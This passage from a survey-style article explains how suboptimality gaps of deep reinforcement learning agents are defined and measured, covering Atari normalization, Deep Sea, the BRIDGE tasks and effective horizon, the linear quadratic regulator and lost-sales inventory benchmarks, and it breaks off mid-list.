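# Measured suboptimality gaps of trained deep reinforcement learning agents

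## What a suboptimality gap is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network for this, and programs trained this way play chess, Go and many Atari video games better than most or all people. The suboptimality gap is how much less reward such a program earns than the best possible behavior would. Theorists often describe the program as if it had found that behavior and the gap were zero. Researchers can compute the gap exactly in some tasks, but in most they have to estimate it by comparing the program with a substitute for the best behavior, such as a human record. The estimate depends heavily on which substitute they choose.

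### Agents, returns and the gap

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard vocabulary, which can be illustrated with a robot vacuum cleaner. The cleaner's control program is the agent and the flat is the environment. The state of the environment at each moment consists of the cleaner's position, its remaining charge and the location of the dust. The agent receives an observation of that state, takes an action (drive forward, turn, head for the charging dock) and gets a reward, say one point per gram of dust. The policy, here a neural network, is the rule that maps observations to actions. It may give each action a probability instead of always picking the same one for a given observation.

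One cleaning run is an episode, and the total reward in it is the return. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there onward if it keeps to its policy. A dusty corner has little value when the battery is nearly flat. (Many definitions also discount, which means that a reward counts for slightly less with every step of delay.)

An optimal policy is a policy whose expected return no other policy exceeds; several may tie. With J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and π* for an optimal policy, the suboptimality gap is

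J(π*) − J(π trained).

If the best policy collects 100 grams per run on average and the trained one collects 80, the gap is 20 grams. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the optimum slightly more narrowly, as the best policy the network can represent. Measuring against the best of all policies gives a gap at least as large, because that policy may be one the network cannot represent.

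The gap describes one policy, usually the one that training ends with, while regret covers the whole of training. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), Osband, Van Roy and colleagues define the regret of an episode as the optimal expected return minus that of the policy in use, and they add this up over all episodes. Suppose the cleaner trains for 1,000 runs while its gap falls linearly from 90 grams to 20. Its final gap is 20 grams and its regret is about 55,000 grams. A second cleaner that collects nothing for 999 runs and then switches to the optimal policy has a final gap of zero but a higher regret, 99,900 grams.

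High regret therefore does not necessarily mean a bad agent. Regret and the final gap are still related. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that, under suitable conditions, a guarantee on regret converts into a guarantee on how much data is needed to learn a good policy. But the final gap matters more for a system that developers train once and then deploy, which is why *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses it for language models.

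### Three training methods

DQN (deep Q-network) learns Q-values. An action's Q-value is the return expected from taking it now and following the policy afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the network's estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally takes a random one to explore actions whose results it does not yet know. François-Lavet and colleagues describe how DQN keeps learning stable by drawing random samples from a memory of past steps and holding the target fixed for long stretches. On Atari, DQN also clips every reward to between −1 and +1. A 1,000-point bonus then counts no more than a single point, so the network trains on a different quantity from the game score later used to evaluate it.

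PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays a batch of episodes, while a second network predicts the return from each state. PPO then makes actions more probable if they did better than predicted and less probable if they did worse. If the prediction was 50 grams and the run brought 60, the update makes the cleaner's actions on that run more probable. Subtracting such a prediction from the return reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction, as *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* explains for policy-gradient methods in general. PPO adds a clip that limits how far one batch can change the probabilities.

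AlphaZero learns board games by self-play, that is, from games against copies of itself, and starts with nothing but the rules. Its network takes a position and puts out a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Before each move, a tree search looks ahead through possible continuations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the chess program Leela, gives the rule for a search of this type. At every position the search follows the move with the highest

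Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move),

where Q is the average evaluation of the positions beyond the move so far, P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. The search therefore starts with moves that the network rates as probable and abandons them if what lies behind them evaluates badly. Training then pulls the network's probabilities toward the search's choices, and its estimates toward the actual results of the games. The network can also choose moves without any search. Researchers call this the raw policy, and it is usually a good deal weaker, so a gap for "AlphaZero" means little until one knows how much search went into it.

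### What to measure against

A return alone doesn't show how close an agent is to optimal. If one agent averages 80 and another 60, the first is better, but both may be poor. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, criticize the usual benchmark suites for this problem, since they generally lack a known optimum.

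The cleanest way to measure the gap is to use a task whose optimal return is known exactly. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) wrote a program that enumerates every state of a game and records every reward and transition. They then worked backward from the last step to compute the optimal return for 155 tasks from three common benchmarks, some with tens of millions of states. Ouerdane and colleagues instead start with a policy and a value function, construct an environment in which that pair is provably optimal, and withhold both from the learner.

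Either way the gap comes out in absolute terms, and the price is the choice of task. The 155 tasks contain no randomness and last between 10 and 200 steps, and for some of them Laidlaw and colleagues had to limit the length to keep the number of states manageable. A small gap on the opening stretch of an Atari game says little about the full game. Nor is the other half of the subtraction always exact: where chance plays a part, the trained policy's return is an average over a finite number of episodes. Ouerdane and colleagues handle this by testing all agents on the same starting states and the same random disturbances. (Their "regret", incidentally, is the extra cost per step of one fixed policy, not a total over training.)

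Chess is too large for this treatment, but parts of it have exact answers. An oracle is a program or table that gives the correct move or value in a position. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses chess tablebases as its oracle. These list the outcome under best play for every position with up to a certain number of pieces, and their makers built them by working backward from positions where the game is over. A solver covers all of Connect Four. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) uses such a solver to separate superhuman play, which beats people or strong programs, from perfect play, which means an optimal move in every legal position.

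An oracle can locate an agent's errors move by move, but the share of correct moves can be a poor measure of the suboptimality gap. Suppose a ten-step task gives one point at the end, and a reference solution lists one optimal action for each step. Policy A departs from the list at three steps, but its alternative actions still earn the point, so it matches the list 70% of the time and loses no return. Policy B follows the list except at one critical step, where with probability 0.1 it takes an action that forfeits the point. On average, it matches the list 99% of the time and loses a tenth of the return.

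The arithmetic behind this is an identity that *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) states as a variant of a 2002 lemma by Kakade and Langford:

J(π*) − J(π) = the expected sum, over all steps, of V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

Here V*(s) is the expected return from state s under optimal behavior, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterward. Each difference V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is the return lost by taking that action. All ten differences are zero for policy A, while policy B has one action that loses a full point, which it takes a tenth of the time. The relevant concept is the criticality of a state, which *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as how much the choice of action there changes the expected return.

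An oracle that accepts every optimal move would count A's three departures as matches, since they lose no points. But the match rate can mislead even with such an oracle. If each departure instead lost a thousandth of a point, A would match only 70% under any oracle, yet its gap would be 0.003, about a thirtieth of B's. Real oracles can also score moves differently from the agent's reward. The Connect Four solver scores a quick win above a slow one, so an agent rewarded only for winning can be marked down for a move that loses it no reward.

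The identity also counts only the states that the policy itself reaches, so the gap leaves out mistakes in positions that never arise. This is harmless for a robot vacuum cleaner but matters more in a game, where an opponent can steer toward those positions. A two-player game also has no single J, because the return depends on who is playing the other side. Exploitability removes that dependence by measuring how much a worst-case opponent wins on average against a fixed policy, beyond the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. A policy that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors may do well against people who favor scissors, but an opponent who always plays paper beats it every round. In large games nobody can compute the worst-case opponent, so researchers train an opponent instead. If the trained opponent wins, it has found a real weakness, but a loss doesn't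 rule out weaknesses that a better opponent could exploit.

Most video games offer neither an optimum nor an oracle. There the comparison falls back on a reference score, ideally the best-known performance, which is the highest score on record by any human or program. Games keep score on very different scales: Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, contrasts Pong, which runs from −21 to 21, with Chopper Command, which runs to 999,900. Researchers therefore normalize:

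normalized score = (agent − random play) / (reference − random play).

A normalized score puts random play at 0% and the reference at 100%, so it depends heavily on the choice of reference. Suppose random play scores 0 and the agent scores 5,000. The agent's normalized score is 125% against a human baseline of 4,000, and one may call it superhuman, but the same agent gets 5% against a record of 100,000.

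*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) rescored Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN. Rainbow's median score across the Atari games was about 200% when measured against the usual human baseline, but 4.2% when measured against human world records, and it beat the record in two of 58 games. The usual baseline is low in many games. For Breakout, the reference table in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human, so an agent reaches 200% with 59.3 points.

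World records are the better reference, but people set them over several hours of play, whereas Rainbow's evaluation stopped after 30 minutes. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from playing time rather than skill. A record is also only a lower bound on the optimal score, so an agent that beats it may still have a large gap. Fan reports a mean across games of 125.92% of the world records for Agent57, an agent from 2020, but a few enormous scores can lift a mean above 100% while the agent stays far below the record in many games.

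Another way to measure the gap is to compare the final policy with the best episodes that the agent itself produced, as Berseth (2025) does in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* This separates good behavior that the agent found but failed to keep from rewards that it never found. The comparison is most reliable in environments without randomness, since elsewhere the best of many thousands of episodes may be partly due to luck. A small gap does not show that the final policy is good, because the agent may never have produced a good episode.

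Many arguments about trained agents predict an agent's behavior by assuming that it follows a policy that maximizes its training reward. We can call this the idealized-optimizer model. The size of the suboptimality gap helps us estimate how much less reward the real agent earns than the ideal one would, and the kind of gap helps us judge where its behavior is likely to differ.

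## Training runs on tasks whose optimal policy has been computed

When researchers know a task's exact optimal return, they can train an ordinary agent on it and measure how far the agent's return falls short. Some of these tasks are small puzzles that their designers built around a known solution. Others are short pieces of ordinary benchmarks, such as the first seconds of an Atari game, in which a computer has searched every possibility. The puzzles are better for finding out why an agent falls short, while the benchmark pieces are better for estimating how often this happens.

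### Deep Sea and other purpose-built tests

Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced bsuite, a collection of puzzles that each test one ability. Its test of exploration is Deep Sea, a grid of N by N cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it goes. Each move to the right costs 0.01/N points. If the agent moves right at every one of the N steps, it earns 1 point at the end. (Which of its two actions means "right" differs from cell to cell, though it never changes during training, so the agent can't just learn to repeat one action.)

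The optimal return is therefore 0.99. Moving left all the way brings 0, and every other route brings slightly less than 0. An agent that has not yet found the point sees only the small costs, and these teach it to go left, away from the point. Random action finds the point once in 2^N episodes on average:

| Grid size N | Chance per random episode | Expected successes in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
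| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 0.01 |
| 50 | 1 in 1.1 × 10^15 | about 10^-11 |

Osband and colleagues ran three algorithms for 10,000 episodes at each even grid size from 10 to 50. DQN and A2C, an older relative of PPO, did not scale to the large grids. Bootstrapped DQN scaled to size 50, and its learning time grew so regularly that they expected it to scale to larger grids too. This algorithm trains several estimates of the Q-values in parallel, picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The estimates differ for moves the agent has rarely tried, so the agent occasionally follows one that gives moving right a high value and keeps moving right for many steps. DQN's random actions are independent, so a long run of right moves is very unlikely.

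Later work extended these results, mostly with new ways of getting the agent to explore what it does not know. In *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020), Bootstrapped DQN lost much of its performance on a version of Deep Sea with random transitions, while the paper's method stayed close to optimal with and without them. In *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023), an algorithm that tracks its uncertainty about the Q-values solved the 30 by 30 grid.

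*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) addresses a weakness in methods that give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent learns of the bonus only after reaching the state, so the bonus gives it no reason to try an action for the first time. The paper's method, VBE, trains one set of networks to match another set whose random weights are fixed. The mismatch is large for actions the agent has never tried and shrinks with experience. When the agent chooses an action, it adds the mismatch to the Q-value. The training rule also carries mismatch backward from later states to earlier ones, so the agent can head toward unexplored states from many steps away.

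They first switched the rewards off and counted how many cells each agent visited in 10,000 episodes. On the 50 by 50 grid, VBE visited all 1,275 reachable cells. Bootstrapped DQN covered grids of size 30 and 35 but no larger ones, and two bonus methods, RND and ACB, largely stopped finding new cells early in training. This is consistent with the earlier result for Bootstrapped DQN at size 50, since an agent can find the rewarded corner without visiting every cell. With the rewards switched on, VBE learned fastest and ended with the highest return. ACB failed, and RND missed the optimal policy in most of its runs. Each method had only five runs, but the differences were large.

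The memory test in bsuite isolates another cause of suboptimality. The agent sees a signal at the first step and must repeat it at the last. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores -1, so the optimal return is 1 and guessing averages 0. DQN did no better than guessing when the test had more than one step, because its network sees only the current observation. A2C, whose network had memory, did well up to 30 steps and then fell to guessing, because Osband and colleagues had trained that network on stretches of 30 steps. DQN's gap on these longer tests is one point when measured against the best of all policies, but zero when measured against the best policy its network can represent.

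On Deep Sea, a standard agent can miss nearly all the available reward, even though a person could solve the task in a minute with pencil and paper. But its designers made it hard on purpose, so its results don't show how common such gaps are. The same limitation applies to similar suites such as MDP Playground, which varies the difficulty of artificial environments along several axes. Colosseum, by Conserva and Rauber, compares algorithms with theoretical measures of difficulty, but Laidlaw and colleagues note that those experiments used table-based algorithms rather than neural networks, in environments with fewer than a thousand states.

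### The BRIDGE tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted equally exact results for tasks that researchers had not designed to be hard or easy to analyze. They computed the optimal returns for 155 tasks, which make up their dataset, BRIDGE. Of these, 67 come from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a benchmark of computer-generated game levels), and 33 from MiniGrid (a set of small mazes with doors and keys).

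Their program keeps a queue of states with untried actions. It takes a state from the queue, sets the game to that state, tries a new action, and records the reward and the next state. If the next state is new, the program adds it to the queue. When the queue is empty, the program merges states that show the same screen, give the same rewards and lead to the same successors. The researchers dropped any version with more than 100 million states, which is why no task lasts longer than 200 steps. Most of the Atari agents act twice a second, so a 10-step task covers about five seconds of play. The researchers also rescaled the Atari rewards instead of clipping them, because clipping can change which policy is optimal.

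They then trained PPO and DQN on every task for up to 5 million steps, with five random seeds and two settings of the most sensitive parameter. During training, they regularly tested the current policy without its random exploration. The tasks contain no randomness, so one test episode gives the policy's exact return. A run succeeded once a test episode reached the optimal return or, for PPO, once more than half of a batch of training episodes did. A task counted as solved if at least three of the five runs succeeded under the better setting.

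PPO solved 95 of the 155 tasks and DQN solved 117. There were 36 tasks that neither solved.

An all-or-nothing count like this treats a tiny shortfall and a complete failure alike. The appendix lists the final returns, and PPO's 60 misses turn out to be very uneven:

- In 18 tasks PPO ended with no reward at all. Most of these are mazes or jumping levels where the reward comes only at the goal, and one is the opening of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.
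- In 33 tasks it ended between random play and the optimum. The median normalized score of these, with the optimum as the reference, is about 72%. The range runs from 18% in Wizard of Wor to 97% in a 50-step version of Atlantis.
- In 9 tasks the listed final return equals the optimum, presumably because some runs got there but too few to count.

So 13 of the 60 were near misses, counting the nine and the four tasks above 90%. This split is approximate because the appendix's two tables do not fully agree. For example, they list a 40-step version of Pong as solved by PPO but give a final return one point below the optimum.

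DQN's 38 misses include 18 tasks where it ended with no reward, and PPO also ended with no reward on 16 of those, out of 18 such tasks of its own. Both algorithms explore by taking random actions, so it makes sense that they fail to find the same rewards. The partial shortfalls overlap less. DQN solved 24 tasks that PPO missed, while PPO solved only two that DQN missed. In Video Pinball, PPO ended with 3,000 points out of a possible 4,100, but DQN reached 4,100 after about 1.6 million steps, so PPO's gap there is due to PPO with these settings rather than the task.

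The short horizons are a more serious limitation, and they probably make the gaps look too small. BRIDGE contains eight versions of Breakout that differ only in length:

| Steps | Optimal return | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| 40 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 22 | 13 | 14 |
| 100 | 44 | 14 | 14 |
| 200 | 60 | 14 | 14 |

Neither agent shows a gap at 20 steps, but at 200 steps both collect less than a quarter of the maximum possible return. Length alone does not produce this gap, since PPO scored 24 out of 25 points in the 200-step version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road.

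Longer training would probably have closed the gaps in some tasks. The same researchers trained PPO and DQN on full-length Atari games for 50 million steps, ten times as many as here. An agent that already gets most of the reward may well learn to get the rest with more training, but more training helps very slowly when the agent has never seen a reward, because it has nothing to learn from. In Deep Sea, for example, doubling the number of episodes lets a random explorer handle a grid only one row larger.

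### Acting greedily on random play

Laidlaw and colleagues also used the full table of states to look for what separates the solved tasks from the others. They computed the Q-values of the random policy, which chooses every action with equal probability. Always taking the action with the highest of these Q-values is optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks, even though the values assume that the agent will play the rest of the game at random.

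| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy action on random-play values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy action on random-play values is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks with this property and 29% of those without it.

A small example shows when the property fails. A robot vacuum cleaner makes three moves, each left or right. If it first goes left, it enters the bedroom and collects 3 grams of dust whatever it does next. If it first goes right, it enters the kitchen, where one of the four possible pairs of remaining moves leads to a pile of 8 grams and the other three lead to nothing. The best policy collects 8 grams. If the robot plays randomly after its first move, it collects an average of 3 grams after going left and 8/4 = 2 grams after going right. An agent that always picks the move with the highest average under random play therefore goes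 left and has a gap of 5 grams. If the pile were 16 grams, the average after going right would be 4 grams, and the same agent would find the best policy.

The researchers turned this idea into a learning algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). It has two parameters: k is the number of moves that it plans exhaustively, and m is the number of random episodes with which it tests each plan. GORP works out the policy one move at a time:

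1. It lists every possible sequence of k moves from the current position.
2. For each sequence, it plays m episodes that repeat the moves already chosen, then follow the sequence, and then continue at random.
3. It averages the returns, finds the best sequence and keeps only the first move of it.
4. It goes on to the next position and starts again, until it has chosen all the moves.

With k = 1, GORP estimates the random-play values and acts greedily on them, so it usually sends the vacuum cleaner to the bedroom. With k = 2, it compares pairs of moves. The best pair in the kitchen averages 4 grams because only the last move is random, compared with 3 grams for the bedroom.

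The effective horizon measures how much of this work a task requires. For each k, let m be the smallest number of random episodes that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With A for the number of actions, the effective horizon H is the smallest value over all k of

k + log_A(m).

GORP then needs T² × A^H steps of experience, where T is the length of the task. In the vacuum example, k = 2 and m = 1 are enough for an even chance, so H is 2 although the task lasts three steps. The difference is much larger for the first 50 steps of Freeway, where H is at most about 10. A worst-case calculation based on all 50 steps would predict about 10^25 steps of training, but PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

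A task can have a long effective horizon for two reasons. It may require a large k because the right move looks bad unless good moves follow it, or a large m because random episodes almost never reach the reward. When only one exact sequence of moves earns a reward, the right first move has a higher average return under random play, but the difference is so small that GORP would need about A^(T−1) random episodes to detect it. The effective horizon is therefore about as long as the task.

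In Deep Sea at size 10, moving right at the start raises a random player's expected reward by 1/512, or about 0.002 points, and carries a penalty of 0.001. An agent that acts greedily on the values of random play therefore goes right. At size 12 the gain is about 0.0005 and the penalty 0.0008, so the same agent goes left. By the same arithmetic, an agent on the 50 by 50 grid would have to plan at least 44 moves ahead to prefer going right.

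### How well the effective horizon predicts the gaps

In BRIDGE, the effective horizon predicts PPO's results fairly well. Among the tasks that PPO solved, the predicted amount of training has a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual amount. Laidlaw and colleagues also predicted whether PPO would solve a task by setting a cutoff on the predicted amount of training. These predictions were right for 86% of the tasks, compared with 63% for a cutoff based on the worst case and 61% for always guessing "solved".

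For DQN the evidence is weaker. The accuracy is again 86%, but always guessing "solved" gives 75%, and a simpler measure that ignores all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps reaches 85%. The researchers also chose each cutoff using the same tasks they tested it on. These tasks are not fully independent, since 16 of them come from just two games, Breakout and Freeway.

The theory still explains much of the pattern in the failures. For Breakout, the upper bound on the effective horizon rises from 4 at 10 steps to 115 at 200 steps, and PPO's gap grows with it. The theory also explains some of the 24 tasks where PPO failed even though acting greedily on the values of random play is optimal. In one of these, the opening of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent choosing randomly among 18 actions reaches the reward so rarely that GORP could need more than 10^12 steps to estimate those values.

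GORP's results suggest that 20 times as much training would narrow the gap in the hard cases but not close it. In the 100-step version of Breakout, GORP scored 4 points after 5 million steps and 19 after 100 million, still less than half of the optimal 44. PPO and DQN might improve at a different rate.

For some tasks, the theory greatly overestimates how much training is needed. For a 30-step version of Pong, it predicts about 5 billion steps, and GORP took more than 80 million, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the neural networks learn once how to hit the ball and reuse the skill in every rally, whereas GORP has to learn each step separately. A long effective horizon therefore suggests that an agent may fall short, but a network can still succeed if the task repeats itself.

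### Adding randomness

An agent can solve any BRIDGE task by memorizing a single sequence of moves, because the same moves always have the same results. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) changed the 155 tasks so that each step has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose. The agent must therefore respond to the state it reaches. The researchers recomputed the exact optimal return for each modified task.

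GORP can't handle this because it relies on returning to the same position repeatedly. Its successor, SQIRL, also explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict the return from any state and action, so experience in one state carries over to similar ones. For k above 1, it then improves the predictions in k − 1 rounds, each time replacing random play at the next step with the action with the highest predicted return.

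The number of episodes needed again depends on how clearly the best action stands out. If Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best in any state, the stochastic effective horizon is the smallest value over k of

k + log_A(1/Δ²).

This has the same form as before, with 1/Δ² in place of m, because distinguishing two averages that differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Halving Δ therefore quadruples the data the agent needs.

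Of 155 tasks, PPO solved 96, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed. In more than half of the tasks, acting greedily on the random-play values still earned at least 95% of the optimal return, so the link between random play and success in training does not depend on memorized sequences. The researchers tuned k and m separately for each task, so SQIRL is more useful for explaining PPO and DQN than for replacing them.

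PPO solved 96 tasks with randomness in the game and 95 in the original experiment, but the two counts are not quite comparable because randomness makes a policy's return vary from episode to episode. Laidlaw and colleagues tested each agent every 10,000 steps and counted a task as solved if the agent's average return over 100 episodes reached the optimal expected return even once. Over 5 million steps, an agent had up to 500 attempts. A policy slightly worse than optimal could easily pass with a lucky batch of episodes, so some of the 96 tasks may still have a small gap.

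## Control and inventory problems with known optimal policies

Engineers and operations researchers found exact optimal policies for some practical problems long before deep reinforcement learning existed. Learned policies do very unevenly on these problems. Some let a machine drift out of control, while others cost within a thousandth of a percent of the minimum. Since the aim is to keep a cost low, the gap usually appears as a percentage of the lowest possible cost:

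(cost of the trained policy − optimal cost) / optimal cost.

### The linear quadratic regulator

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner should keep a fixed distance from a wall as it drives alongside. Each second it measures its deviation x in centimeters and shifts sideways by u, while the uneven floor adds a small random push e. Its next deviation is x + u + e. The penalty each second is x² + u², which discourages both drifting and hard steering.

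This is a one-dimensional case of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a basic problem of control engineering. In general the state and the action have several components. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, writes the problem as

next x = Ax + Bu + e, with a cost of xᵀQx + uᵀRu per step.

The matrices A and B describe how the system moves, and the designer chooses Q and R to weigh deviations against effort. Over a long run, the optimal action is always −Kx, a fixed multiple of the state. To find K, one solves the Riccati equation for the matrix M,

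M = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA,

and then computes K = (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, explain what the solution means: without noise, xᵀMx is the lowest possible future cost from state x.

For the vacuum cleaner, A, B, Q and R all equal 1, and the equation reduces to M² = M + 1. M is about 1.62 and K about 0.62, so the best policy corrects 62% of the deviation every second. Correcting the whole deviation is 24% worse than the optimum, while correcting half of it is only 3% worse. A cleaner that never steers drifts farther and farther from its line, and its percentage gap grows without limit.

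### Learning the regulator from experience

Given A and B, a computer can find the optimal controller almost instantly. Recht measured how much experience a program needs when A and B are not given. In his simplest test, the controller applies a force to an object described by its position and velocity, in simulations of ten steps each.

The classical approach estimates A and B from the data and solves the Riccati equation for the estimates. With data from one simulation, it produced a controller indistinguishable from the optimal one. The controller from least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which estimates Q-values instead of a model, was also indistinguishable from the optimal one. Policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO, needed tens of thousands of steps to learn two numbers, thousands of times as many samples as the fitted model. Recht could not get it to converge without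 two common refinements.

None of these controllers used a neural network, which makes the cause of the shortfall easier to find. Their policies had the same linear form as the optimal long-run controller, so they were able to represent a good one. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) proves that policy gradient can reach the optimum on this problem. Noise slows it down, because the method varies its actions at random and judges them by a total reward that also depends on everything else in the episode. In an extreme example from Recht, subtracting a million from every reward leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged but makes the basic method about a million times slower.

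A harder test simulates cooling a data center with three heat sources. Without cooling, each source's temperature deviation grows by about 1% per step. A program that estimates a slight decline will cool too little, and the temperature may keep rising. The fitted-model approach made this mistake fairly often when it had little data. Recht and his collaborators therefore designed a controller that allows for errors in the estimates and proved a bound on its percentage gap that halves each time the amount of data quadruples. The model-free methods, which learn without estimating A and B, were still far behind with ten times as much data. LSPI, which had matched the optimum in the simpler test, did worse than random search.

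*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reports 100 trials of random search on the same cooling system. The method changes the entries of K slightly, compares the results and moves K toward the changes that did better. It found nearly optimal controllers but needed orders of magnitude more data than the fitted model. A model-free method's gap on this problem therefore depends mostly on when training stops.

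Mania and colleagues proposed LQR as a benchmark because nobody knows the optimum for the simulated walking robots that researchers normally use. Their random search found linear policies that scored over 11,500 points on the humanoid, the hardest of those robots. This was the highest published score at the time, so earlier neural-network policies had been suboptimal.

### The lost-sales problem

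A shop orders stock every period, and each order arrives a few periods later. Each unit left at the end of a period costs 1 to store. Each unit the shop is short costs 4 or 9, depending on the version of the problem, and the customer goes elsewhere. The shop chooses its orders to minimize the average cost.

If customers waited for their goods, the shop would only need to track one number, its stock plus all orders on the way, minus what it owed them. The optimal rule would be a base-stock policy, which tops this number up to a fixed level. When customers leave instead of waiting, the best order also depends on when each earlier order will arrive. Dynamic programming can still find it by computing, for every possible state, which order has the lowest total of immediate and expected future costs. But the number of states grows exponentially with the delivery time. If the stock and each outstanding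 order can take 21 values, there are about 194,000 states for a delivery time of four periods and about 17 trillion for ten.

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2018) tested an A3C agent on six versions small enough to solve exactly, with an average demand of five units. A3C is a close relative of A2C in which several learners update a shared network. *Deep controlled learning of dynamic policies* (Van Jaarsveld, 2020) later tested Deep Controlled Learning (DCL), a method designed for such problems, on a larger set that includes these six. The table gives the percentage gaps of both agents and of three rules that specialists had devised by hand. The capped base-stock rule also limits the size of each order. The two-period myopic rule is based only on the expected costs around the time the order arrives.

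| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | Base-stock | Capped base-stock | Two-period myopic | A3C | DCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 0.0003% |
| 4 | 3 | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 4 | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 2 | 3.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 4.8% | 0.001% |
| 9 | 3 | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 0.004% |
| 9 | 4 | 6.3% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 0.02% |

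A3C beat the plain base-stock rule in five of the six versions but lost in all six to the capped rule, which has only two parameters. DCL's largest gap in the table is 0.03%, and in every row its gap is at least 50 times smaller than that of the best hand-made rule. Van Jaarsveld could measure such small gaps because he calculated each policy's average cost exactly. Gijsbrechts and colleagues estimated A3C's cost by simulation, which is precise enough for gaps of several percent.

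The extended version of van Jaarsveld's paper reports gaps of at most 0.10% on 24 small versions. It also covers longer delivery times, for which it lists costs instead of gaps to the optimum. With a delivery time of six periods and a cost of 4 per lost sale, the best base-stock rule costs 5.51 per period and DCL costs 4.87. Measured against this best-known performance, the gap of the base-stock rule is

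(5.51 − 4.87) / 4.87 = 13%.

The rule thus costs at least 0.64 more per period than the true optimum, about as much as storing two-thirds of an unneeded unit.

These percentages are not comparable with normalized game scores. A shop that never orders loses five sales per period and pays 5 × 4 = 20. If this policy scored 0% and DCL scored 100%, the base-stock rule would score (20 − 5.51) / (20 − 4.87), or 96%, even though it costs 13% more than DCL.

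The choice of costs also affects comparisons between inventory problems. Gijsbrechts and colleagues tested A3C on six versions of dual sourcing, in which a shop can buy from a cheap, slow supplier or an expensive, fast one. A3C's gap was below 2% in all six, though a specialized rule again did better each time. The gaps may be smaller than in the lost-sales tests partly because each unit costs at least 100 here, while the lost-sales tests set the purchase price to zero. If the total cost includes purchases that no policy can avoid, the same excess cost is a smaller percentage of it.

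With delivery times toward the upper end of the tested range of five to ten periods, where the hand-made rules were weak, A3C beat the base-stock, capped base-stock and constant-order rules. It had learned to alternate between ordering four and five units, which kept its average order close to the average demand of five. The researchers then wrote a simple rule that orders four or five units at random, with a tuned probability, and it matched A3C.

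### Noise, tuning and the simulator

A3C's gaps of 3% to 7% also depended on a long search, in which Gijsbrechts and colleagues tried about 250 combinations of training settings for each version of the problem. Each combination took about 24 hours of processor time, and computing for the lost-sales and dual-sourcing tests cost about $2,500. Many of the runs ended in policies that never ordered or that piled up stock without limit. The table therefore shows what A3C can achieve after careful selection, and an untuned run could easily be far worse. Van Jaarsveld used the same settings for every version of the problem and needed 5 to 11 minutes for each, although on five nodes of a supercomputer.

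He attributes much of the difference to how the two methods handle chance. A3C simulates a shop period by period and evaluates each order by the costs that follow. If the shop orders too little and demand happens to be low, the order looks good. The same state may come up only once or twice in training, so the agent has little opportunity to correct the error.

DCL instead compares the possible orders in the same state:

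1. It selects a few thousand states that the shop is likely to reach.
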